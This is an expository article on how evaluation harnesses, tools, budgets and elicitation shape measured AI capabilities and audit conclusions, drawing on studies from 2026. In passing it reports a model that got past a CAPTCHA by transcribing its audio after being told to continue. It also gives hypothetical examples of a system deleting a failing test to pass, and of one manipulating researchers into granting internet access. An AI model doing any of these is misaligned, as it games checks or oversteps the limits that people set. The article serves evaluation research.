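# How evaluation environments shape measured AI capabilities and the informativeness of audits

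## What an evaluation measures: model, harness, environment and affordances

In an evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, evaluators give the system a task, let it work and grade the result. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, government institutes and private auditors run them to check developers' claims, and regulators have begun to expect them. Tests of chatbots were mostly lists of questions with a way of marking the answers. Current systems also run programs, edit files and search the web over many steps. Their scores depend on the trained network, but also on the software around it, the machines it can reach, the time and money that evaluators allow, and the rule for counting a success. Two teams can therefore test the same model and publish different figures without either having made a mistake. Readers need to know how a team set up its test before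 they can conclude anything from its figure, such as what the model could do for a criminal or whether it beats a rival.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a website lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, and evaluators ask a model to fix it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) uses a similar example to name many of the parts of an evaluation. The task is a single test with its inputs and its criterion for success. Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between attempts. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every command, reply and piece of reasoning. The outcome is the final state of the environment, which can differ from what the transcript suggests. For example, a model may say it has fixed the login page when the page still accepts an empty password.

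A grader is the logic that scores a trial. Anthropic's example uses several. Two tests submit an empty password and a missing one, and pass if the login is refused. Another check looks for a blocked login in the security log, automatic tools scan the new code for flaws, and a second model grades the code's quality against written criteria. Anthropic adds that, in practice, evaluators of coding systems mostly use only the tests and the grading model.

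The model is the trained network alone. It takes in text and returns text, so it can't act on its own. A harness gives the model its instructions, offers it tools, carries out the commands it writes, feeds back the results, keeps notes, retries after errors and determines when to stop. Many authors call this a scaffold. Anthropic calls it the agent harness to distinguish it from the "evaluation harness", which hands out tasks and collects grades. Only the agent harness is part of what is being tested, and "harness" without an adjective usually means the agent harness. A model together with its harness and settings is an AI system, and nearly every published score for an agent is a score for a system.

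The environment is the setting in which the system acts, here the website's files, the machine that holds them and any network connection. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for action that the system has in that setting. They might include running the site's own tests, looking up the fault on the internet or installing a missing package. The budget is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), turns and attempts allowed for the task, along with the time and money. Elicitation means drawing out the system's best performance, for instance by rewriting the prompt, choosing better tools or raising the budget.

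Researchers disagree about what belongs to the system under test and what belongs to its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw the narrowest boundary, defining a language model as the mathematical function that its parameters compute. They treat everything else, even the program that splits text into tokens, as a background condition of the test. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, also include standing prompts and any database from which the model retrieves text. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, think that no boundary is correct for every purpose. They compare the problem to a wine glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and box together are not, and either is worth measuring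 if evaluators say which one they measured. This view seems right. They complain that evaluators commonly publish scores that mix the model's properties with those of its surroundings without saying so.

An audit, in the sense that best fits this subject, is broader than an evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether evidence supports a claim, which may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of processes. Sharkey and colleagues likewise treat evaluations as one kind of check within auditing, alongside audits of security, deployment, training design and governance. Usage varies, however, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts audits among the forms an evaluation can take. The broader sense of "audit" is useful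 because it separates establishing how often a system repaired the login page, which an evaluation can do, from judging whether that result supports the developer's statement that the system is safe to release, which is a matter for an audit. A third-party audit is one that a body outside the developer carries out.

### What a system could do, and where

Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI models, developed a framework for tracing the causes of harm that an AI system might do. It works backwards from the harm to the system's behaviour and the affordances available to it, then to its capabilities and propensities, and then to its training, its security and the institutions around its developer. To include affordances in this chain, the framework divides "capability" into three sets of behaviours.

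A system's contextual capabilities are the things it could do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are those plus whatever it could do after using its present affordances to obtain more. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could obtain them.

Web browsing separates the absolute from the contextual. A system that knows how to operate a browser but has no internet connection is absolutely capable of browsing and contextually incapable of it. A chatbot saved on a disk in cold storage is a more extreme case, since it can do nothing at all until someone loads it. For reachable capabilities the example is arithmetic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided. Given a browser, it could find a calculator page and get the sum. Six-digit addition then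 lies outside its contextual capabilities and inside its reachable ones. (How many steps "right now" covers is a matter of convention, and for systems that routinely take many steps the line between these two sets gets blurry.)

The nesting follows from the definitions, and a little notation makes it plain. Write B(a) for the behaviours open to a system with affordances a. The contextual set is B(a). The reachable set is the union of B(a′) over every a′ that the system could bring about starting from a, with a itself among them. The absolute set is the union of B(a′) over every a′ whatsoever. Each union contains the one before, so

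contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute.

If the system is given an internet connection, its a becomes larger, so B(a) grows. The reachable set grows too, because more sets of affordances come within the system's reach. The absolute set does not change, because it already covered all affordances, including an internet connection. In the repair task, a system that guesses at the fault may find it once it has permission to run the site's tests, although only its situation has changed. Training, by contrast, changes the system itself. While a network learns from a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may be growing fast, but all it can do in its surroundings is predict the next piece of that text.

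Absolute capability is a very permissive concept, as the arithmetic example shows. If a calculator page is enough to make addition an absolute capability, then so is any other tool that can do a task for a system able to operate it. Reachable capabilities are often more informative for someone worried about harm. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system connected to the world only by a terminal that it uses to talk to researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities would be large if it could manipulate the researchers into granting it internet access.

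The harness is also hard to classify in this scheme, because it usually contains both standing prompts and programs, which the scheme treats differently. Standing prompts count as part of the system, so a prompt with documentation for hacking software changes the system's absolute capabilities. A program that passes one model's output to another counts as an affordance and does not change them. But adding a tool commonly also means adding a prompt that explains how to use it. More affordances therefore leave absolute capabilities strictly constant only if the prompts stay fixed, and evaluators who report "the same system with more tools" have often tested a slightly different system.

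None of the three sets covers a system's propensities, or what it tends to do. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, usually declined requests for harmful content, but users who got around its refusals showed that it could produce such content. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as a capability together with a propensity not to use it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most advanced models, separates the same concepts in its list of sources of risk. It lists the ability to use tools under capabilities, access to tools under affordances, and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways under propensities.

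### Capability as a curve

Sets of behaviours have a limitation: a behaviour is either in the set or out of it. Repairing programs isn't like that. The same system may fix simple faults nearly always and intricate ones now and then. Voudouris and colleagues build their account around this gradation. A capability, they argue, is a disposition, like the fragility of glass. A glass is fragile while it stands untouched on a shelf, because of what would happen if something struck it, and one measures its fragility by finding how the chance of breakage rises with the force of the blow. They write a disposition as

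p(v | π, θ),

the probability p of a behaviour v, given the properties π of the context and the properties θ of the system. In the running example v is a repair that passes the tests. π might be the number of files that the repair has to change. θ stands for whatever it is inside the system that interacts with π to produce success or failure; it is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. To measure the capability, evaluators hold the system fixed, vary π and record how p responds. They need not understand the mechanism inside the network, just as one can test glass without a theory of its molecules.

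The relation is a capability when the features in π make the behaviour harder or easier, and a propensity when they make it more or less attractive. For example, the probability that a system gives out dangerous instructions might depend on whether the user offers a moral justification, seems to be in urgent need, or appears to be supervised. None of these features affects the system's competence to write the instructions.

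The following invented numbers illustrate a possible response curve for the repair task. They come from a logistic curve, the usual S-shape in the theory of mental testing, for two imaginary systems. Both succeed half the time when a repair involves four files, but System B's success rate falls three times as steeply as System A's.

| Files to change | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
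| 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 2 | 88% | over 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 27% | 5% |
| 6 | 12% | under 1% |
| 7 | 5% | under 1% |

On a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks) with the same number of repairs at each level, both systems score 50%. With the three hardest levels removed, B leads by 86% to 77%. With the three easiest removed instead, A leads by 23% to 14%. Only the selection of tasks differs between these comparisons.

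This is the core of the case that Voudouris and colleagues make against benchmark averages. Their own example is a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. They compare the figure to taking the temperature of tea without any theory of heat, by dipping eight indicators into it: some tubes of unknown liquid with a mark on each, a piece of chocolate, two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number does go up with real temperature. It also depends on which indicators happened to be in the kitchen, and it provides no basis for a statement about anything hotter than the tea. In symbols, the average is

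S = Σ w(π) · p(v | π, θ),

where w(π) is the share of tasks with property π. The people who assemble the benchmark choose w, often for convenience, and the sum discards the shape of the curve.

I<!-- -->t would be a mistake to conclude that averages are worthless.

If a firm knows what repairs it needs and the benchmark has the same mix, S is the success rate the firm should expect. Harding and Sharadin call a test ecologically valid when it resembles the conditions of use. More generally, validity is the degree to which a result supports the claim drawn from it, so a score can be valid for one claim and not for another. The average becomes unreliable when people apply it to a different mix of tasks, as safety evaluations routinely do because nobody can run the dangerous tasks themselves.

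More elaborate statistics don't automatically remove the problem. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together from a table of passes and fails. Voudouris and colleagues object that difficulty then means only "what many systems failed", which doesn't explain why they failed and can change whenever someone adds a system to the table. They want evaluators to set the difficulty scale beforehand, based on features of the task.

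Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to do this for propensities, using written rubrics to place each test item on a scale. They also argue that the curve has a different shape. More capability never hurts, so the capability curve only rises, whereas one can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their example offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10. They model success as a product of two logistic curves,

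P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is now specifically the system's level of risk aversion, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which it chooses well, a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. The result is a hill. Remove the upper limit, by letting b_u go to infinity, and the ordinary capability curve comes back. The hill shows how success on one fixed item varies across systems, while the table above shows how the success of one fixed system varies across tasks.

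All of this depends on knowing which features belong in π, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody does yet. There is no mature theory of what makes a mathematical problem hard for a language model, or of which cues lead it to deceive. The number of files in a repair is a guess at what makes the repair difficult, and the age of the code or the clarity of the error message may matter more. They see finding the right features as the central task for the science rather than a defect in their framework, and point out that people made progress with thermometers while holding false theories of heat. That is a fair defence of their definition, but a weaker defence of their hope of extrapolating from harmless tasks to forbidden ones, as engineers infer the strength of a beam without breaking it. Engineers can do this because they know which quantities matter, both at the loads they test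 and at the loads that would break the beam.

Even placing a context on an agreed scale is hard. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, wrote rubrics for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and conformity, each on a scale from −3 to +3. One language model generated 8,376 test items aimed at particular ranges of the scale, and another rated the items by the rubric without seeing the intended range. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the items that could be compared, and both ends were within one level on 83.2%. This agreement is good enough for a coarse profile but not a fine one, and it doesn't show whether the features in the rubrics drive behaviour. These proposals also aren't independent support for one another, because José Hernández-Orallo is an author of all three.

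### Three claims and the set-up for each

Evaluators have to work without a finished theory of π, but they can decide in advance which claim a test should support and build the set-up to suit it. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, which are applied to the login page in the last column below.

| Claim | Set-up it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ | Let the system run tests, keep notes and retry, then see whether it can repair the page |
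| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for all, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | Give two models the same tools and the same number of turns |
| Robustness of safeguards: the protections around a model withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary, within a defined budget | Leave the filters on and have a skilled attacker try to get help with breaking in through the faulty page |

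A shared harness makes models easier to compare because a difference in scores then reflects a difference between the models. But the harness can lack something that one model needs, in which case the score understates what that model can do. Tuning a separate harness for each model avoids this problem, but the scores then compare whole systems rather than models, and OpenAI wants evaluators to label them that way. As an example of a controlled comparison, OpenAI cites METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it announced the change and tested models again with the new set-up.

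When an evaluation tests safeguards, the strength of the attacker has to match the claim. If a filter stops a few crude requests, that is evidence that it resists crude requests, but not that it resists experts. An attacker with an unrealistically large budget makes the danger look greater than it is. In its code, the European Commission similarly asks providers to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors they are worried about, match the tools and harness of the expected use, and test safety measures under adversarial pressure.

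OpenAI has a stake in how outside evaluators test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding harness. The request is reasonable when the claim is about what users of OpenAI's products can do. It is less obviously neutral when the claim compares OpenAI's model with another company's, though a rival's harness would raise the same doubt. Publishing the harness with the score lets readers judge for themselves.

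The scheme does not cover claims about propensity, and OpenAI leaves open how third parties should test them. A single setting in which the system breaks into the website proves that it can. Sharkey and colleagues point out that showing it tends to do so requires at least a representative sample of the settings in which it might act, and there are an enormous number of these. Strong elicitation is right for a capability claim but can mislead evaluators about propensity. If they adjust the prompt until the system "repairs" the login page by deleting the test that fails, they learn that it can behave this way, but not how often it would do so for an ordinary programmer with an ordinary prompt. That frequency may also change under a harness that lets the system work for longer.

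## How the harness changes the score

The limit on how long a system can work is one of many rules in its harness. Researchers disagree about how much these rules affect the score. Some have measured gains of 10, 20 or 30 points from changing the harness, while others have found differences no larger than those between two runs of the same set-up. What a harness does during a run explains how both can be right.

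### The loop

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures,

h = (C, U, T).

C builds the context, which is the text that the model receives before it acts. U carries out the action and records what happened. T checks whether the run is over. Let s stand for the state of the run: the history so far, the files, any written plan and the budget that remains. While T(s) = 0, the harness repeats

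c = C(s),  a ~ π_m(· | c),  (o, s′) ~ U(· | s, a; x).

C turns the state into a context c. The model m draws an action a from its response distribution π_m. U then executes a in the environment of task x, which yields an observation o and a new state s′, and the loop repeats. The model is used only to produce a, and its response depends only on c, so it can use an earlier step only if C includes some record of that step in c.

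The context that the harness sends at every step begins with standing instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the growing history. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and descriptions at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding harness), 7,000 in OpenCode (an open-source product), and 800 in mini-SWE-agent (a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line).

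A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so a long history eventually overflows. Many harnesses prevent this by compaction, in which a model, usually the one under test, summarises the older steps and the harness sends the summary in their place. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of compaction using their own harness, in which they could switch off individual mechanisms. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, on browser tasks in hospital administration with a limit of 65,536 tokens per request. With compaction off, the history overflowed in 67 of 72 runs, and the success rate fell from 44% to 5%.

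Compaction can also lower scores. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added it to mini-SWE-agent for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which systems write a whole program from scratch. Scores fell by 4.9 points for one model and 3.9 for another, which they attribute to lost requirements and debugging details. The two results are compatible because a summary is better than an overflow but worse than a full history that fits, and most of the histories in the ProgramBench runs probably would have fitted. Wang and colleagues saw compaction in only 2 to 5% of runs with the larger limits that commercial harnesses normally use, so in most tests it can't raise or lower scores much.

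Next, the harness has to carry out the action. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a set format, and the harness rejects anything that doesn't fit. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function, so models had to find a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command. Mostly, the models found the tool but called it directly by name. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had calls rejected for this reason in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. It reached the same score as before but used three times as many tokens.

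Such a mismatch can end a run. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in several harnesses, including OpenHands, an open platform that works with models from many companies. In OpenHands, the model Kimi K3 kept issuing an edit command without the text to insert. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and 48 of Kimi's runs ended this way. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, another harness, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

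Harnesses seem to rarely rescue a model by retrying on its behalf. In the matched runs that Li and colleagues studied closely, the model itself started the response to 180 of 192 failures. It mattered more whether the harness reported the failure at all. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and it opened an image editor with a command that never finishes. PI, a minimal harness, sets no time limit on commands, so the model got no response and the run ended at its 40-minute deadline with no output. Under openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds. The model worked out the cause, found that the editor had already written the finished image, checked it and passed. Li and colleagues concede that the finished image was partly luck, but the failure under PI is still poor evidence that Kimi can't recover from a hung program.

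The harness ends a run when the model signals that it is finished, the budget runs out or something breaks. Harnesses differ in what they count as broken. Most cap the length of a single response. When a response reaches the cap, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, whereas OpenCode treats the fragment as the end of the run. Liu and Han found 34 OpenCode runs of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, that ended this way. All but one failed, and in 32 the system had not changed any files.

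Stopping rules can affect a model's behavior as well as its score. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, encountered a CAPTCHA during one of the web tasks that Li and colleagues set. In three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. PI and DeepSeek's own harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the system twice to continue with the task. The system then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle, got past the check and received full marks. An evaluator studying propensities would draw different conclusions from these runs, although the model and the task were the same.

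Many of these faults stop a system from delivering an answer rather than making its answers worse. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects on calculation and record-search tasks. For a given model, the share of runs that produced any answer differed between harnesses by as much as 54 percentage points, but on questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting a "valid completion rate", the share of runs that end normally and produce something the grader can mark, whether right or wrong. This seems easy to add to any published score, and would help readers see that some failures may have little to do with the problems themselves.

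### Evidence for large effects

The best-known comparisons come from leaderboards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite one for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of faults in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models that all used the standard harness. On a smaller set of repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one.

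The gap is even wider on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after staff switched to a less restrictive harness. They also corrected faulty grading and unclear tasks, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the harness.

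Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue from evidence like this that when leading models of similar ability attempt long tasks, their scores often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. If so, model rankings may partly reflect which harnesses developers happened to use.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct demonstration. Here are the numbers of tasks that two models solved out of 63 on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems:

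| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 (57.1%) | 31 (49.2%) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 (34.9%) | 33 (52.4%) |
| PI | 19 (30.2%) | 38 (60.3%) |
| openJiuwen | 26 (41.3%) | 34 (54.0%) |

Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in PI. Anyone who tested in only one of these harnesses would have reported a clear lead or a clear deficit, depending on which one they used.

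*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more formal experiment, with hypotheses registered before the data came in. It compares three harnesses on GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves searching the web and reading files. One harness used a simple loop, another wrote a plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Each model attempted each question three times. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. Within the Claude family, the strongest model gained the most on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

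The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software defect broke. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two harnesses, which may explain some of the gap.

### Evidence for small effects

METR measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. It mostly uses two general harnesses, which readers suspected were holding the models back. One, ReAct, is a plain loop. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest several actions at each step, has other copies rate them, and carries out the one rated best. In February 2026 METR tested the suspicion by comparing ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5.

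METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. It used the bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times, to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the estimate. METR's explanation is that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run unattended. For example, GPT-5 in Codex would end a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

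This is useful evidence that METR's published horizons aren't badly understated, but it doesn't show that harnesses are interchangeable. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so each product was compared with the general harness that already suited its model. The lack of a significant difference may also just mean that the test was too small to detect one.

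Liu and Han dealt with that last problem. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repairs. They cut off internet access so that systems couldn't look up the fixes. They also reran unchanged set-ups, which most earlier studies had not done. A rerun shows how much a score moves when nothing about the system has changed, and a harness effect should be larger than that.

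On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the pass/fail outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. Switching the model changed it on 26%. No harness seemed to do reliably better on particular tasks. In a check on two models, a pair of harnesses had different outcomes on 12 tasks in both runs. The same harness passed both times on 5 of these tasks, and a different one passed each time on the other 7.

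No harness led on average across the seven models. Liu and Han ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks, where eight of the twelve pairwise differences between harnesses were within 5 points. Averaged over those four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though one's opening text is twenty times as long as the other's. The data are consistent with a difference of up to 2 points either way.

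There were two exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. The loss is better established because it comes from more tasks and has a plausible cause in the cut-off responses described above. That cause is not certain, since raising OpenCode's cap on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, slightly short of statistical significance. The 14-point lead probably overstates the true effect, because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set, and the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

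The harness changed costs more than scores. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, and the higher cost brought no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10% across the three harnesses. Li and colleagues similarly found that GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 each, but 52.4% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94 each.

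### How large a difference a test can detect

Part of the conflict comes from small tests that researchers ran only once. When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails help to show which is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each of these disagreements is like a coin toss. Five disagreements would all favour the same harness with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. For six, the probability is about 3%. A test therefore needs at least six disagreements to show a statistically significant difference.

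In Liu and Han's first comparisons, the harnesses disagreed on about 14% of tasks. With 45 tasks, that gives six disagreements on average, and often fewer. Even if one harness did better on all of them, the test would detect its advantage only 62% of the time. It would detect a difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445 tasks, there are about 62 disagreements, and the test detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

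A standard approximation gives the difference δ that a test detects with a probability of 80%:

δ ≈ 2.8 √(d/n).

With 445 tasks, the smallest difference the test can detect 80% of the time is 5.0 points. With 45 tasks, the calculation gives 15.6 points, which is more than the disagreements between runs could produce, so no difference would be detected that reliably. Detecting a 2-point advantage would take about 2,700 tasks, over five times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. The test can detect smaller differences if runs disagree less often. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han could detect a difference of 3.7 points with 445 tasks. Evaluators can also remove some of the noise without new tasks by averaging repeated runs.

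Liu and Han give an example of how a single run can lead a team to report a harness effect that is not significant over two runs. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

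The same arithmetic shows which of the large effects could be due to chance, assuming that reruns disagree about as often elsewhere. Li and colleagues ran each of their 63 Terminal-Bench tasks once, so they could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points, or eight tasks. Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands is smaller than that, so a rerun could have erased it, but GPT's lead of 19 tasks in PI is much larger. The harness therefore clearly changed the gap between the two models, but it may not have reversed their order. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 9.5 points between Claude Opus 4.5's two scores, because SWE-bench Pro has several hundred tasks.

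### Why some effects are real and large

The differences that survive this check come largely from particular combinations of model and harness. Wang and colleagues estimated how much. They ran five models in five harnesses, three times each, and split every average score y into parts,

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε,

where μ is the overall mean, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the harness, γ the extra effect of that particular pairing and ε the variation between runs. Across four kinds of medical task the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the pairing for another 12% and repetition for 18%. On searches through long patient histories the harness and the pairing together reached 40%. Only 2 of the 20 leading harnesses were clearly ahead of the runner-up, and both cases involved the same model.

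These figures are evidence against the claim that the harness usually matters as much as the model, but they don't settle it, because Wang and colleagues tested mid-sized open models and the claim is about leading ones. One version of the claim, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, is also flawed because it counts the variance due to model-harness pairings as part of the harness's effect. That variance belongs no more to the harness than to the model, and Wang and colleagues prove that it drops out of a fair comparison between the two. The answer also depends on which models and harnesses are included, since almost any harness will look important if the models are nearly equal in ability, but trivial if one of them is much weaker than the rest.

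Some apparent harness effects come from the way the harness is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite Zheng and colleagues, who found that the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links a harness to a particular test) and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han had to make a similar repair themselves. OpenCode downloads its search program at first use, which fails without a network, so they installed it in advance. Li and colleagues' results also include problems that have little to do with harness design. They counted 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI as failures because faults in the connection to the model's provider cut them short.

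The harness's effect also depends on the kind of task. On SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model they tried and by 2.7 with the strongest. They conclude that better models need less help with repairs, but with 300 tasks, both gaps are close to what reruns could produce. Their results are firmer on ProgramBench, where a system may have to write tens of thousands of lines of code. The strongest Qwen model scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7% in OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code, and a strong DeepSeek model showed nearly the same pattern. Weaker models did not consistently benefit from the more elaborate harness on this benchmark.

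The studies suggest that mature, properly connected harnesses give similar scores on familiar, fairly contained tasks. The clearest case is software repair, which developers have probably trained their models on a good deal. Large effects tend to appear when the task is long or unusual, or when the model has a habit that the harness handles badly. METR's result fits this pattern less clearly because its tasks include long ones. Perhaps its general harnesses were already good enough that further engineering would add little for those models.

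### A shared harness or a fitted one

A controlled comparison in a shared harness should include at least one rerun, and its ranking holds only for that harness. If an important decision depends on the order of two models, it is worth testing them in a second and third harness. If Li and colleagues had used only OpenHands, they would have missed GPT-6 Astra's large advantage in PI.

A minimal harness such as mini-SWE-agent is an attractive choice for comparing models because it doesn't belong to any of the companies that make them. It seems to lower scores only slightly on software repair, but the ProgramBench results show that it can lower them by 8 or 9 points on larger projects, and the effect may not be the same for every model. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower when moved to another.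 A shared harness can therefore favour models trained on records from a similar one.

When a capability claim requires a harness fitted to the model, the developer's own product is worth trying but may not be the best choice. In the comparisons by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators should try several harnesses and read the records of failed runs for hung commands, rejected tool calls and responses that stopped halfway. They can fix many of these faults easily, and doing so often helps more than adding another planning stage. They should then rerun the best set-up and report the new score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

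If a shared harness understates every model's capabilities by a similar amount, their ranking changes little. The error matters much more when a developer or regulator wants to know whether a system could carry out an attack.

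## Budgets, elicitation and what a failed test shows

If evaluators stop a run too soon, the test can wrongly suggest that the system couldn't carry out an attack. A run that reaches its budget usually counts as a failure, so it looks the same in the results as a run in which the system finished its work and got it wrong.

### Runs that hit the limit

Let T be the number of tokens that a system needs to succeed on a given run, with T infinite if it would never succeed, and let B be the token budget. If T is at most B, the evaluators see the success and know T. If the run reaches B first, they learn only that T is greater than B. Statisticians call this a censored observation. A medical study that ends after five years produces the same kind of observation for patients who are still alive, because the researchers know that these patients survived at least five years but not how long they will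 live. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents and distinguishes the true time to success from the time at which the evaluators cut the run off.

The share of runs that have succeeded by budget B is

S(B) = P(T ≤ B),

which can only stay level or rise as B grows. A published score is usually one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising at B, the score is a lower bound on what the system could do with more.

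Only some failures are censored, and the proportion varies widely. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which systems direct a simulated robot, only 8.6% of failed runs had used up their budget, and the rest submitted an answer or stopped early. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of all runs ran out of budget without producing a score, and the same set-up often finished on some reruns and not on others.

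*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a stopped run as censored only if the stopping rule was fixed in advance and did not depend on the system's behaviour. A run that ends because the system can't write a valid tool call does not count as censored, because the stop is evidence about the system.

A run cut off by its call limit was not necessarily close to success, either. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) took four tasks on which a system had failed all five attempts with a limit of 30 calls, and made 20 new attempts with a limit of 60. Only one succeeded, at call 17, which was within the original limit. Seventeen ended after three invalid tool responses in a row, mostly after call 30, so the larger budget mainly gave the system more time to fail in this way. But the sample is small. If 13.9% of attempts succeeded after call 30, there would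 still be a 5% chance of seeing no such successes in 20 attempts.

### How scores grow with the token budget

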